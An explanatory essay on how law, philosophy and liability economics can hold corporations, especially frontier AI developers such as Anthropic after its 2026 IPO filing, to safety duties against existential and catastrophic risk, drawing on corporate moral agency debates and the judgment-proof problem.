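# Holding corporations and other organisations to safety duties against existential risk

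## The question and the terms it needs

Some organisations do work that could kill much or all of humanity if it went wrong badly enough. Companies train ever more capable AI systems, laboratories alter dangerous viruses, and states keep nuclear arsenals. A safety duty is a moral or legal requirement to take precautions against a harm, whether or not the harm happens. Moral philosophy, the economics of accidents and law all deal with the problem of how to hold organisations to such duties when the possible harm is this large. Most of the measured evidence comes from older industries such as nuclear power and oil. The main current case is the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models.

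One of them, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, filed on October 26, 2026 to sell its shares to the public. US securities law requires a company doing this to tell investors how they might lose money. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these "risk factors" filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with about 38 pages for SpaceX, a rival that went public in June. Much of the list is ordinary, such as the risk that staff might leave or computing power might run short, but in one sentence Anthropic reported that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reprints the full sentence.

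That statement is weaker than most headlines suggested, because it is conditional and reports other people's worries. A company also has a legal motive to list every hazard it can think of, since shareholders may sue over one it left out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and critical reading, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company was playing the danger down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Nolan also notes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

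Anthropic kept building new models. In a September draft of its prospectus, the company called a continuous run of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to a Reuters review of the draft published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Earlier that month, it had said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. In a letter to investors that Ortutay quotes, the founders say they started the company in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares before trading began on November 19, a record sale according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

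A case like this raises three questions. Can an organisation bear a duty to prevent such a harm, or do only the people in it have duties? Would it neglect the duty if no one intervened? And can law or other institutions make it comply?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose that only people can bear moral duties. Courts could still impose legal duties on a company, as they already do, but moral blame for a reckless release would have to fall on particular directors and engineers, perhaps none of whom had done much wrong. Or suppose that a company can bear the duty and that everyone who works there is sincere about it. The company might still neglect precautions because its rivals are moving faster, or because nearly all the harm would fall on outsiders. On the other hand, directors would die along with everyone else if their company caused human extinction,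 which ought to make them careful. If that were enough, outside enforcement would add costs but little safety.

### Existential risk and catastrophic harm

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and whether the victims could recover. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Their worst case would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of the definition covers outcomes short of human extinction, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The loss must be permanent, so Bostrom classed even a world war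 fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

Catastrophic harm means harm to very many people that falls short of extinction but may exceed what any firm could pay for. For example, a laboratory leak that started a pandemic and killed ten million people would cause catastrophic harm.

The difference matters greatly in law because much of the law's control over dangerous conduct operates after the damage is done. When gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people, survivors sued, prosecutors brought charges, and legislators in other countries wrote new rules for chemical plants. Bostrom lists Bhopal and Chernobyl among the kinds of disaster that people have learned to manage by trial and error. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, no court to punish and no other firm to learn from the mistake, so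 the prospect of paying damages for it gives a company no reason to be careful. Any tool meant to prevent extinction has to act earlier, either on the dangerous work itself or on smaller accidents that may come first. Catastrophic harm leaves survivors and usually courts, so liability can still have some effect, though the firm may run out of money long before it has paid all the claims.

The line between the two is less clean than the definitions suggest. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid but object that researchers have concentrated on single events that would kill everyone directly. Slower and more roundabout paths could end in the same place, and may be likelier. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

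Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as a new virus. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb, such as public distrust of the authorities. Exposure is the extent of contact between the hazard and the vulnerability. Nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale, so the formula can guide thinking but can't be used to calculate risk. It does show that an organisation can raise existential risk without making anything that could kill everyone. One example is AI surveillance that helps the police stop someone from engineering a pandemic but also helps a totalitarian regime find its opponents. A safety duty limited to technologies that could cause extinction in a single event would miss such contributions. A duty based on catastrophic harm would catch more of them and give courts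 and regulators smaller events to work with.

### What a company is in law

A company is a legal person, a technical status that lets it own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and continue to exist when its owners and managers change. Since a company can act only through people, courts need a rule about whose acts count as the company's, and countries have chosen different rules. Under a traditional English test, only the acts of the senior people who form the company's "directing mind" count. In 1972 the House of Lords held that the manager of a supermarket branch was not one of them. Other systems also count the acts of ordinary employees.

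A company's shareholders own it and have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Suppose investors put $50 million into a company, and it does $1 billion of damage when its assets are worth $80 million. The victims can collect at most $80 million, and they may have to share it with other creditors. The investors lose their $50 million but keep their houses and savings, except in rare cases, mostly involving fraud, where a court sets limited liability aside. This protection lets strangers pool money for large projects without having to watch one another. It also lets shareholders profit from a risky project without bearing all the losses it might cause.

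Shareholders rarely run the company themselves. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and supervises large decisions. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. They do not normally owe these duties to people outside the company who might die in an accident. Regulation and accident law, which apply to the company, protect outsiders instead.

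Some companies adopt a legal form that widens what the board must consider. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies register. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This loosely worded duty permits the board to give up profit for safety but does little to specify when it must.

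### Organisations that are not companies

Profit is only one of the motives that can push an organisation towards danger, and several of the older cases involve bodies without shareholders. Bostrom traces the first human-made existential risk to a government project. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the project's physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, ran a particle collider from 2000 to 2026 that critics thought might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

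International research bodies are even harder to reach through the courts. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border of France and Switzerland, built the Large Hadron Collider, which a few critics feared would make a black hole that would swallow the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's study of the attempts to stop the collider in court, explains that CERN had 20 member states at the time, each with one vote on its governing council. CERN is a legal person in every member state, so it can sign contracts there, but it is immune from legal process in France and Switzerland, where it operates. Someone in Geneva who thinks its experiment will kill them therefore cannot sue it in a Swiss court in the ordinary way. CERN's scientists are not disinterested either, and Johnson argues that a particle physicist who testified against the collider would have had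 reason to fear for their career.

Universities and research institutes do much of the world's work on pathogens, and the rewards there are publication and grants. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the result. Nonprofits have no owners to demand a return, but they need donors, and some control profit-making companies.

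A human-machine organisation is one in which AI systems do a substantial share of the work or decision-making. Any of the bodies above may also be one. Anthropic already fits the description. In passages of the prospectus that Nolan quotes, the company reports that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Rules that depend on identifying the employee who knew of a danger or gave the order were made for organisations of people.

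### Four kinds of safety duty

To demand that an organisation "be safe" is to demand one of several quite different things.

A duty to take care lets the organisation do the work but requires reasonable precautions, such as testing a model before release or keeping a virus inside a sealed laboratory. The organisation decides what is reasonable, though a court or regulator may later disagree. A duty to disclose requires the organisation to tell someone what it knows about the danger. Anthropic's risk factors are disclosures under a duty of this kind, owed to investors. A company could fully meet that duty without making anything safer.

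Under a duty to obtain permission, an outsider judges the danger before the work starts. Nobody in the United States may operate a nuclear power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A duty to refrain forbids the work. The states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop or produce germ weapons. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sought at least a temporary ban when they asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt it. The court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and Johnson points out that no court had addressed whether the machine was dangerous.

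These duties place different demands on whoever enforces them. A regulator who grants permission must understand the technology well enough to refuse permission, which is hard when most of the experts work for the applicants. A ban needs less judgement in each case but gives up all the benefits of the work. The duty to take care is the easiest to impose, but if the only penalty for breaking it is a lawsuit after the harm, it carries no penalty for causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

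### Duties under uncertainty

People who know a technology well can disagree widely about whether it could end humanity. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI could kill humanity within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that even superintelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves, which would remove a main step in the argument that they are dangerous. Neither side has a record of past cases to draw on, so figures like Hubinger's are judgements rather than measured frequencies.

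The collider dispute was more one-sided, since nearly all physicists thought the fear baseless. Their strongest argument was that cosmic rays have always produced collisions more energetic than any machine's, with no visible ill effect. But their stated reasons for confidence changed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energies needed to form a black hole. A later safety paper considered the possibility that one might form, and argued that in some scenarios it would grow too slowly to matter. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied that the danger could not be ruled out. The collider has since run for years without harm, but one of the reasons physicists gave for expecting this did not hold up, so it is fair to want someone outside the laboratory to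 check their reasoning.

A duty can apply before such disputes are settled. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still broken the law, because the law forbids taking the risk. Bostrom makes the same point about the first atomic test. Igniting the atmosphere turned out to be physically impossible, but the physicists did not know that beforehand, and given what they knew, there was a risk. The size of the possible harm also matters. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and few regulators would approve a factory with that expected toll. The figure leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

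Under the same arithmetic, Johnson observes, a large enough loss tends to outweigh even a tremendous discount for improbability. Anyone with a frightening story could then stop any experiment. A claim therefore has to meet some threshold of credibility first, and someone has to apply that threshold. The duty should probably scale with the evidence. A remote but coherent worry might oblige an organisation only to investigate and publish its findings, while a danger to which its own chief executive gives a probability of at least 10% would seem to require much more.

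## Whether an organisation can bear a duty of its own

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company running the ferry was extremely sloppy about safety. The law still held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the deaths, because it required finding a guilty individual first, and the sloppiness ran through the whole company. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap.

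The reckless release of an AI model could leave the same gap. Individualists about responsibility hold that only human beings can be to blame, so if the faults of a company's members add up to very little, there is no more blame to assign. Collectivists hold that the company itself can owe a duty and break it, even if none of its members did anything seriously wrong.

List is a collectivist, but he warns against defending collectivism by appealing to the responsibility gap alone. If pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre and people get hurt in a stampede, there may be nobody to blame, and it would be silly to blame the crowd. Perhaps nobody was to blame for the ferry disaster either. Collectivists have to show that a company differs from a crowd in some way that makes it capable of having duties.

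### Intentions that belong to the company

*The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), by the American philosopher Peter French, is the best-known attempt to show that a company can be accountable in its own right. French started from the ordinary idea that we hold someone to account for an event when their intentional act caused it. On this view, a company is accountable if some acts are intentional on its part, and not only on the part of people inside it.

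French found such acts in what he called the corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds each post and who answers to whom, and a set of rules, mostly in bylaws and policies, for recognising which decisions count as the company's. If five directors agree over dinner to buy a rival firm, the company has not yet decided to buy it, but it does so if they vote for the purchase at a formal meeting after the finance department has reported on the price. The company's reasons can also differ from the directors' reasons. One director may vote for the purchase to please a friend and another to get home early, while the company buys the rival to enter a new market, because that was the aim in the policies and reports on which the decision was based.

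French at first concluded that companies are full moral persons, a claim he later gave up. Many philosophers have kept the more modest claim that companies are agents. Critics objected that organisation charts don't reflect how firms actually make decisions. Collins, in *Corporations' Duties in a Changing Climate*, grants that decisions also result from bargaining and informal conversations. In her view this does not matter so long as the formal and informal processes together produce beliefs and goals that are coherent over time.

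### The release panel

The problem that philosophers now call the discursive dilemma makes it hard to maintain that "the company decided" is shorthand for what most of the deciders wanted. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a version of it in a 1986 study of courts with several judges.

Suppose an AI company has a three-member panel that decides whether to release a new model. Under the company's rules, the panel must release the model if the safety tests were adequate and the model passed them, and must otherwise hold it back. The members judge as follows:

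| Member | Were the tests adequate? | Did the model pass? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. The panel votes two to one that the tests were adequate, two to one that the model passed them, and two to one against releasing it. But its own rule requires release if the tests were adequate and the model passed them. A panel that adopted all three majority views could not explain its decision to a regulator or use it as a guide for the next model.

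The panel therefore needs a procedure that can overrule a majority on some question. It could vote only on the two premises and apply the rule to the results, in which case the company releases a model that two of the three members wanted to hold back. It could vote only on release, in which case the model is held back but the panel has no agreed reason for doing so. Or it could hold the model back unless all three members accept both premises, which is the most cautious arrangement but gives each member a veto.

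The split can be wider with more premises. In List's version, three judges consider three conditions for finding a defendant liable, and each judge thinks a different condition fails. All three would therefore clear the defendant, but if they vote on each condition separately, the court finds him liable. More generally, no group that wants consistent views on several connected questions can follow its majority on every question in every case.

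This matters for blame if the released model kills people. If the panel voted on the premises, B and C can truthfully say they thought the model should not be released. In a panel built like List's court, every member could say so. List concludes that members may still be to blame for carrying out a decision, authorising it or designing a bad procedure, but that their shares of responsibility do not always add up to the group's.

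### When a group is fit to bear responsibility

A group needs more than views of its own to be responsible, since a cat has aims and nobody thinks it has duties. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit give three conditions for responsibility, which Schwenkenbecher sets out in *Why Business Firms Have Moral Obligations to Mitigate Climate Change* (2018). The group must face a choice between options that can be good or bad, right or wrong. It must also have the understanding and evidence to judge those options, and the control to choose between them.

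Companies face such choices, and they often have better evidence about their own products than anyone else. List and Pettit also require understanding, which means that the members, who can all make moral judgements in their private lives, can put such judgements on the group's agenda and have the group settle them. A company would lack this moral understanding, however clever its staff, if no employee could raise the question of whether it is right to release a product.

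On this view, a firm could escape responsibility by being badly organised, as the ferry company may have been. List therefore suggests that the state should give powerful organisations in high-stakes work a charter or operating licence only if they can show that they meet the conditions for responsibility. A virus laboratory, for instance, would have to show before it opened that a moral objection from its staff could reach its decision-makers and change what they do.

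### The case against

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has argued against corporate moral responsibility since his article *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). He mainly argues that only people act. In his view, someone is morally responsible for an act when they form the intention and carry it out with a body under their own control. A company has no body, so employees do everything we credit to it, and each of them could have refused. If the intention comes from the company's structure and an employee carries it out, neither the company nor the employee meets both conditions.

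Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, also attacks the kind of inference that collectivists draw from cases like the release panel. They are right that something can be true of a group and false of every member, but they infer from this that the group must be a separate agent. A crowd can fill a stadium when no member of it can, and we do not conclude that the crowd is a being separate from its members. He considers talk of corporate intentions "as-if" talk, like saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer.

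David Rönnegard argues in *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency* (2013) that even if companies had intentions, they could not choose them for themselves, because a company's intentions result from its members' choices and the procedures those members set up, and the company has no further power to decide otherwise.

Another objection is that an entity that feels nothing cannot be guilty, because guilt in the full sense seems to involve remorse and punishment seems to require someone who suffers it. Leffler (2023) develops the point about feeling in *Zombies Incorporated*, named after the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. Leffler holds that a real mental state is one its owner could at least possibly experience. On this view, companies have no beliefs or desires because they experience nothing, and they only mimic agents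 that do have them.

Leffler's main evidence is how we think we may treat companies. It would be monstrous to kill or maim someone for driving a car that burns far too much fuel and spreading falsehoods about the climate. But we may shut down or break up a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads the same falsehoods, even if it has done exactly as much damage as that person. Leffler argues that if companies were agents of the same type as people, we would owe them the same type of concern, and we plainly do not.

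### How far the replies succeed

Velasquez's weakest point is that a company has no body of its own to act with. We blame a gang leader who orders a murder even if the leader never touches the victim. Velasquez can answer that the leader has a mind, but then the dispute is about whether a company's intentions are real rather than whether it has a body.

List argues that organisations' aims and beliefs are real because we cannot explain what organisations do without them. Economists explain what firms do by their aims and beliefs, just as Cold War strategists explained what the superpowers did, and if science can't explain something without assuming a property, we have some reason to believe the property exists. List claims only that this reason is provisional, which seems about right. Three sets of votes and a rule completely explain what the release panel does. Nobody could explain a firm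 of 50,000 people this way, so it is useful to talk about the firm's aims and beliefs. But economists also find it useful to talk about what "the market" expects, and few of them think the market has a mind.

The collectivists have a stronger case on free choice. When a company takes a risky decision that ends in disaster, its board may have considered the safer course and rejected it, so it could have done otherwise in a fairly ordinary sense. List adds that the company's own aims can make the difference to what happens. An employee who refuses to carry out a policy may be replaced by someone who will, and the policy goes ahead.

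Replies to the objection that companies cannot feel usually separate duties from rights. List thinks that companies almost certainly have no experiences and so have no moral claims of their own, only whatever rights it is useful for people to give them. Duties depend on being able to judge reasons and act on them. *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, by Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, summarises Jon Garthoff's point that infants are the reverse case, since they have rights but no obligations. Leffler says that his argument mostly does not address whether companies can deserve blame. The objection is therefore strong against corporate guilt, if guilt means remorse, but much weaker against corporate duty. Philosophers have not reached a consensus, though Schwenkenbecher reports growing acceptance that companies can in principle be moral agents.

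### How much a company can owe

Even if companies can bear duties, those duties might be slight, and many people in business would say that a firm's only real duty is to make money within the law. Collins answers that companies exist to make a profit, but not necessarily the largest possible one. A company can pursue other aims for their own sake, as long as nobody forbids its members to bring moral considerations into its decisions.

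She then argues that large companies' duties on climate change are both weighty, meaning other duties do not easily outweigh them, and demanding, meaning they can require large sacrifices. She bases this on three principles: an agent has a duty if it can reduce the harm, if it has benefited from injustice, or if it has culpably caused the harm. She takes each principle to be sufficient for a duty, and takes them to add up when more than one applies.

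Companies differ from individuals most in their ability to affect the climate. One person's flight or steak makes very little difference, but companies act through plans and policies that cover millions of such events. Collins cites an estimate of 1.55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2010, against 3 to 30 tonnes a year for an average Australian. Even at 30 tonnes each, it would take more than 50 million Australians to match the company. States owed it to their younger citizens to regulate emissions, and companies benefited from the states' failure to do so because they could profit from polluting. On culpability, she cites a finding that 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement account for 63% of industrial carbon and methane emissions over some 260 years. Half of that came after 1986, by which time she thinks they could no longer plead ignorance.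 These totals include fuel that customers burned, but Collins argues that customers had few alternatives, while the biggest producers had the money and technology to change the system.

Not all of this carries over to existential risk. Nobody could hold a company culpable after it had caused extinction, and it is disputed whether AI companies are profiting from a failure to regulate. The argument from ability transfers best, because a frontier developer can delay a release or pay for more testing, which its customers cannot do. Collins treats each principle as sufficient on its own, so ability could ground a demanding duty to prevent the harm, though the case would have less support than the one on climate.

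A company's duty also creates duties for its members. Each must use their role, as far as it allows, to get the company to decide to do what its duty requires and then to do it. The most junior employee in Collins's examples reads customers' gas and electricity meters, and may be able to do little more than raise the matter with colleagues and managers. Shareholders count as members too, and must consider more than profit when they vote for directors. Whether an employee should resign or go to the press is a separate question about their duties as a private person.

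### Why "the AI industry" owes nothing

People often say that the AI industry has a duty to slow down or to spend more on safety. Collins's *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that this can be literally true. A duty is a duty to do something, and only agents can do things. Groups such as "polluters" and "the affluent" have no procedure for making decisions as a group, so they cannot act or have duties. The AI industry is in the same position, since it has no board and nobody can make decisions in its name. Anthropic and OpenAI are agents if any companies are, but "the AI industry" is just a name for them and their rivals together.

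Whether a group is an agent affects what one company owes when another is careless. Philosophers speak of "taking up the slack" when someone does more than their share because others have done less. The idea makes sense inside a company, because roles divide the company's duty into shares. After an Air New Zealand jet crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people, an inquiry put most of the blame on "incompetent administrative airline procedures" rather than on the people who made the mistake. One can sensibly ask which of the airline's members should bear the cost of making amends, and whether some should bear more because others will not pay. A group that is not an agent has no duty to divide into shares, so its members have no slack to take up.

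A frontier developer therefore can't defend itself by saying that it has done its fair share of the industry's safety work. It also doesn't become responsible for a reckless rival's share just because the rival left it undone. Its duty depends on how much good it can do and how much it would have to sacrifice. The rival's conduct can still affect that duty by making a precaution more valuable or nearly useless. Outsiders also have what Collins calls responsiveness duties, which are duties to push a company towards doing what it should, and rivals could presumably owe these to one another.

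Companies could change this by founding a joint body with its own decision procedure, which would be an agent and could have duties to divide. A looser tie might also be enough. Collins argues that when people commit to one another to pursue a goal, and one of them causes harm while pursuing it reasonably, the others should help bear the burden. If that holds for companies too, developers that had made safety pledges to one another should share the burden of an accident that one of them caused while acting reasonably, but not of a reckless one.

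### What turns on the dispute

Most legal duties can bind a company whether or not it has a mind. Even in criminal law, Mihailis Diamantis, whom Mansell and colleagues also discuss, tries to stay neutral on this question. He argues that a company that has merged or split up is still the same offender only if it keeps the organisational failing that led to the crime.

It is harder to blame a company without assuming that it can do wrong. A criminal conviction, unlike a tax, condemns the offender, and it is odd to condemn something that could not have done wrong. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that business ethics and corporate criminal law are both committed to holding companies responsible but too often justify this with "attenuated fictions" and "poor analogies". Leffler thinks we have practical reasons to blame companies anyway. Parents tell a small child that it is responsible for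 eating the sweets, knowing that it could hardly help itself, because this may improve its behaviour later. Blaming a company could be a similar bluff. Other sceptics expect such blame to backfire. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* attributes the weakness of voluntary corporate responsibility to the mistake of treating companies as moral agents, and recommends treating better corporate behaviour as a political goal.

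Whether an organisation can bear a duty most directly affects the choice of whom to punish. If Velasquez is right, prosecutors should pursue individual officers, because a fine on the company falls on shareholders and staff who may have done nothing wrong, while the people who made the decision keep their jobs. If List is right, prosecuting only individuals would leave no one held responsible in cases like the ferry disaster, and a court could justly fine the company, restrict its operations or close it. Closing it would hurt employees and investors, whose interests count, but on List's and Leffler's views it would not wrong the company itself.

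## Why a firm spends too little on preventing very large harms

A court can't take more from a company than the company has, and the company knows this when it decides how much to spend on safety. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave the standard analysis, using the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident there could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company could lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build the plant when it should not, and spend too little on safety once it has.

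### The model

Suppose a firm spends x on precautions against an accident that would do harm H. The probability of the accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

Society does best when the total of the firm's spending on precautions and the expected harm that remains is as small as possible. The first precautions usually cut the risk more than later ones, so the firm should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

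Now suppose the firm is under strict liability, which means that it must pay for any harm it causes, even if nobody can show that it was careless. A firm with assets W can't lose more than W, so if it cares only about money it will minimise

x + p(x)min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the firm could pay for all the harm, the two sums would be identical, and self-interest would lead it to take the right amount of care. If it could not, the unpaid part of the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide.

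Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $5 billion on further testing.

| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | 1% of $10 trillion = $100 billion | $5 billion + 0.5% of $10 trillion = $55 billion |
| Expected cost to the firm | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | $5 billion + 0.5% of $100 billion = $5.5 billion |

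The testing costs $5 billion and prevents $50 billion of expected harm, but it saves the firm only $0.5 billion, so the firm declines to do it. These figures are invented, but a harm of $10 trillion is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus.

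A richer firm would take more care. In this example, a firm worth more than $1 trillion, as a few technology companies are, would pay for the testing. But a firm worth $2 trillion would still refuse to pay $15 billion for the same cut in risk, even though the cut is worth $50 billion to society. Shavell proved more generally that under strict liability, care rises with a firm's assets, and a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

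Courts often use a negligence rule instead, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell found that this gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive, because proper care frees it from liability altogether. If $5 billion of testing counted as proper care, it would save the firm the whole $1 billion of expected liability rather than half of it, which is still less than the testing costs. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that the ranking of the two rules reverses when precautions cost money, since Shavell had assumed that care does not use up assets the victims could claim. In this example, correcting that assumption is worth about $25 million to the firm, and it would decline to do the testing under either rule.

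The firm also has to decide whether to release the model at all. Suppose the release would earn it $20 billion and benefit nobody else. Even with the extra testing, the expected harm is $50 billion, so society would be better off without the model. But the firm's expected liability is only $1 billion, so it releases the model.

### Why insurance does not fill the gap

Firms usually insure against losses they couldn't afford. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full cover, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. At a fair price, insurance against a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damages costs $100 billion, which is everything the firm in the example owns, and 99% of that would protect other people. Shavell showed that even a firm that dislikes risk will buy no cover if its assets are below a certain level.

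Even a firm that wanted full cover might find nobody to sell it. A risk is uninsurable in this sense if the harm could be so large that neither the firm nor its insurers could compensate the victims. Anthropic described such a risk when it warned, in a statement Nolan quotes, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

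The warning about insurers' capacity comes from a company with a legal motive to warn and does not measure what insurers could pay, but it is plausible. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion, so a $10 trillion catastrophe would be eighty times as large. Shavell's possible remedies include making parent companies liable and requiring firms to insure, but compulsory insurance would work on this scale only if insurers could provide the cover.

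### Evidence from toxic waste

Limited liability also protects companies that own other companies. A parent company can put dangerous work into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary can't pay its victims, the parent usually does not have to. Muchlinski (2010) objects in *Limited liability and multinational enterprises* that this pushes risks onto outsiders when the corporate group is better placed to bear them.

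Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how this protection affects pollution. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and the EPA recovered only a fraction of the money.

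US appeals courts used to disagree about when a parent company had to pay an insolvent subsidiary's liabilities. In some regions the parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some cases if it had the power to. In others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader rules. This gave parents more protection in the regions that had used those rules and changed little elsewhere.

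Akey and Appel used this as a natural experiment. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling. In their main tests, they compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so one company's troubles or a change in demand for one chemical is unlikely to explain the results.

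In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Where the parent was publicly traded, the rise was about 17%. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase. Output and employment hardly changed, so the rise did not come from higher production. Instead, the plants made at least 15% fewer improvements to their production processes that would have reduced pollution. The extra pollution came from subsidiaries with weaker credit, which were the most likely to leave a bill unpaid, as Shavell's model predicts.

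This is good evidence that companies take less care when someone else will bear the loss, but a poor guide to how much less care a frontier developer takes. The average Superfund cleanup cost $43 million, and other pollution laws still applied to these plants, which may be why the effect was fairly modest. An AI catastrophe could be far larger relative to the firm's assets, which should further weaken its incentive to take care, but nobody has measured this.

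### Would fear of death be enough?

The model leaves out the risk that the firm's owners, directors and staff could themselves die in the catastrophe. That might give them a strong reason to prevent it, even if they care little about having to pay damages.

Suppose the accident would kill everyone, including the firm's 10,000 people, who each value their own life at $10 million. US agencies use similar figures to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. These lives add $100 billion to what the firm stands to lose, so cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% is worth another $0.5 billion. The firm now gains $1 billion from a precaution that costs $5 billion, and still declines. The harm to everyone else has grown far more, because the firm's people are only one in 800,000 of those at risk. At the same $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion, though nobody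 should take that as a real sum of money.

The answer depends on the figures. At $10 million a life, each of the 10,000 people would pay $50,000 to halve their 1% risk of death. If each would pay $450,000, the firm would break even on the testing, and some people at AI companies are rich enough to pay that. But $450,000 buys less than a ten-thousandth of the testing, so each person has a reason to leave the cost to the others. Self-preservation still doubles what the firm will spend in the original example, and any precaution that halves the risk for less than $1 billion will go ahead.

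Some people may even see faster progress as safer for themselves. Anthropic told investors that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", ABC News reports, and someone old or ill who believes this may fear delay more than an accident. Dario Amodei runs the company despite his own high estimate of the danger, so a high estimate alone does not make someone stop. He may think that others would build the technology anyway, and rivalry between firms is a separate cause of neglect.

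The model assumes that a firm cares only about money, but people also have consciences. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) compares companies to artificial creatures with goals of their own. He warns that some companies treat legal penalties as a cost of doing business, as the firm in the model does. But he also argues that US law lets companies consider other people's interests if they can justify doing so by its long-term value to shareholders.

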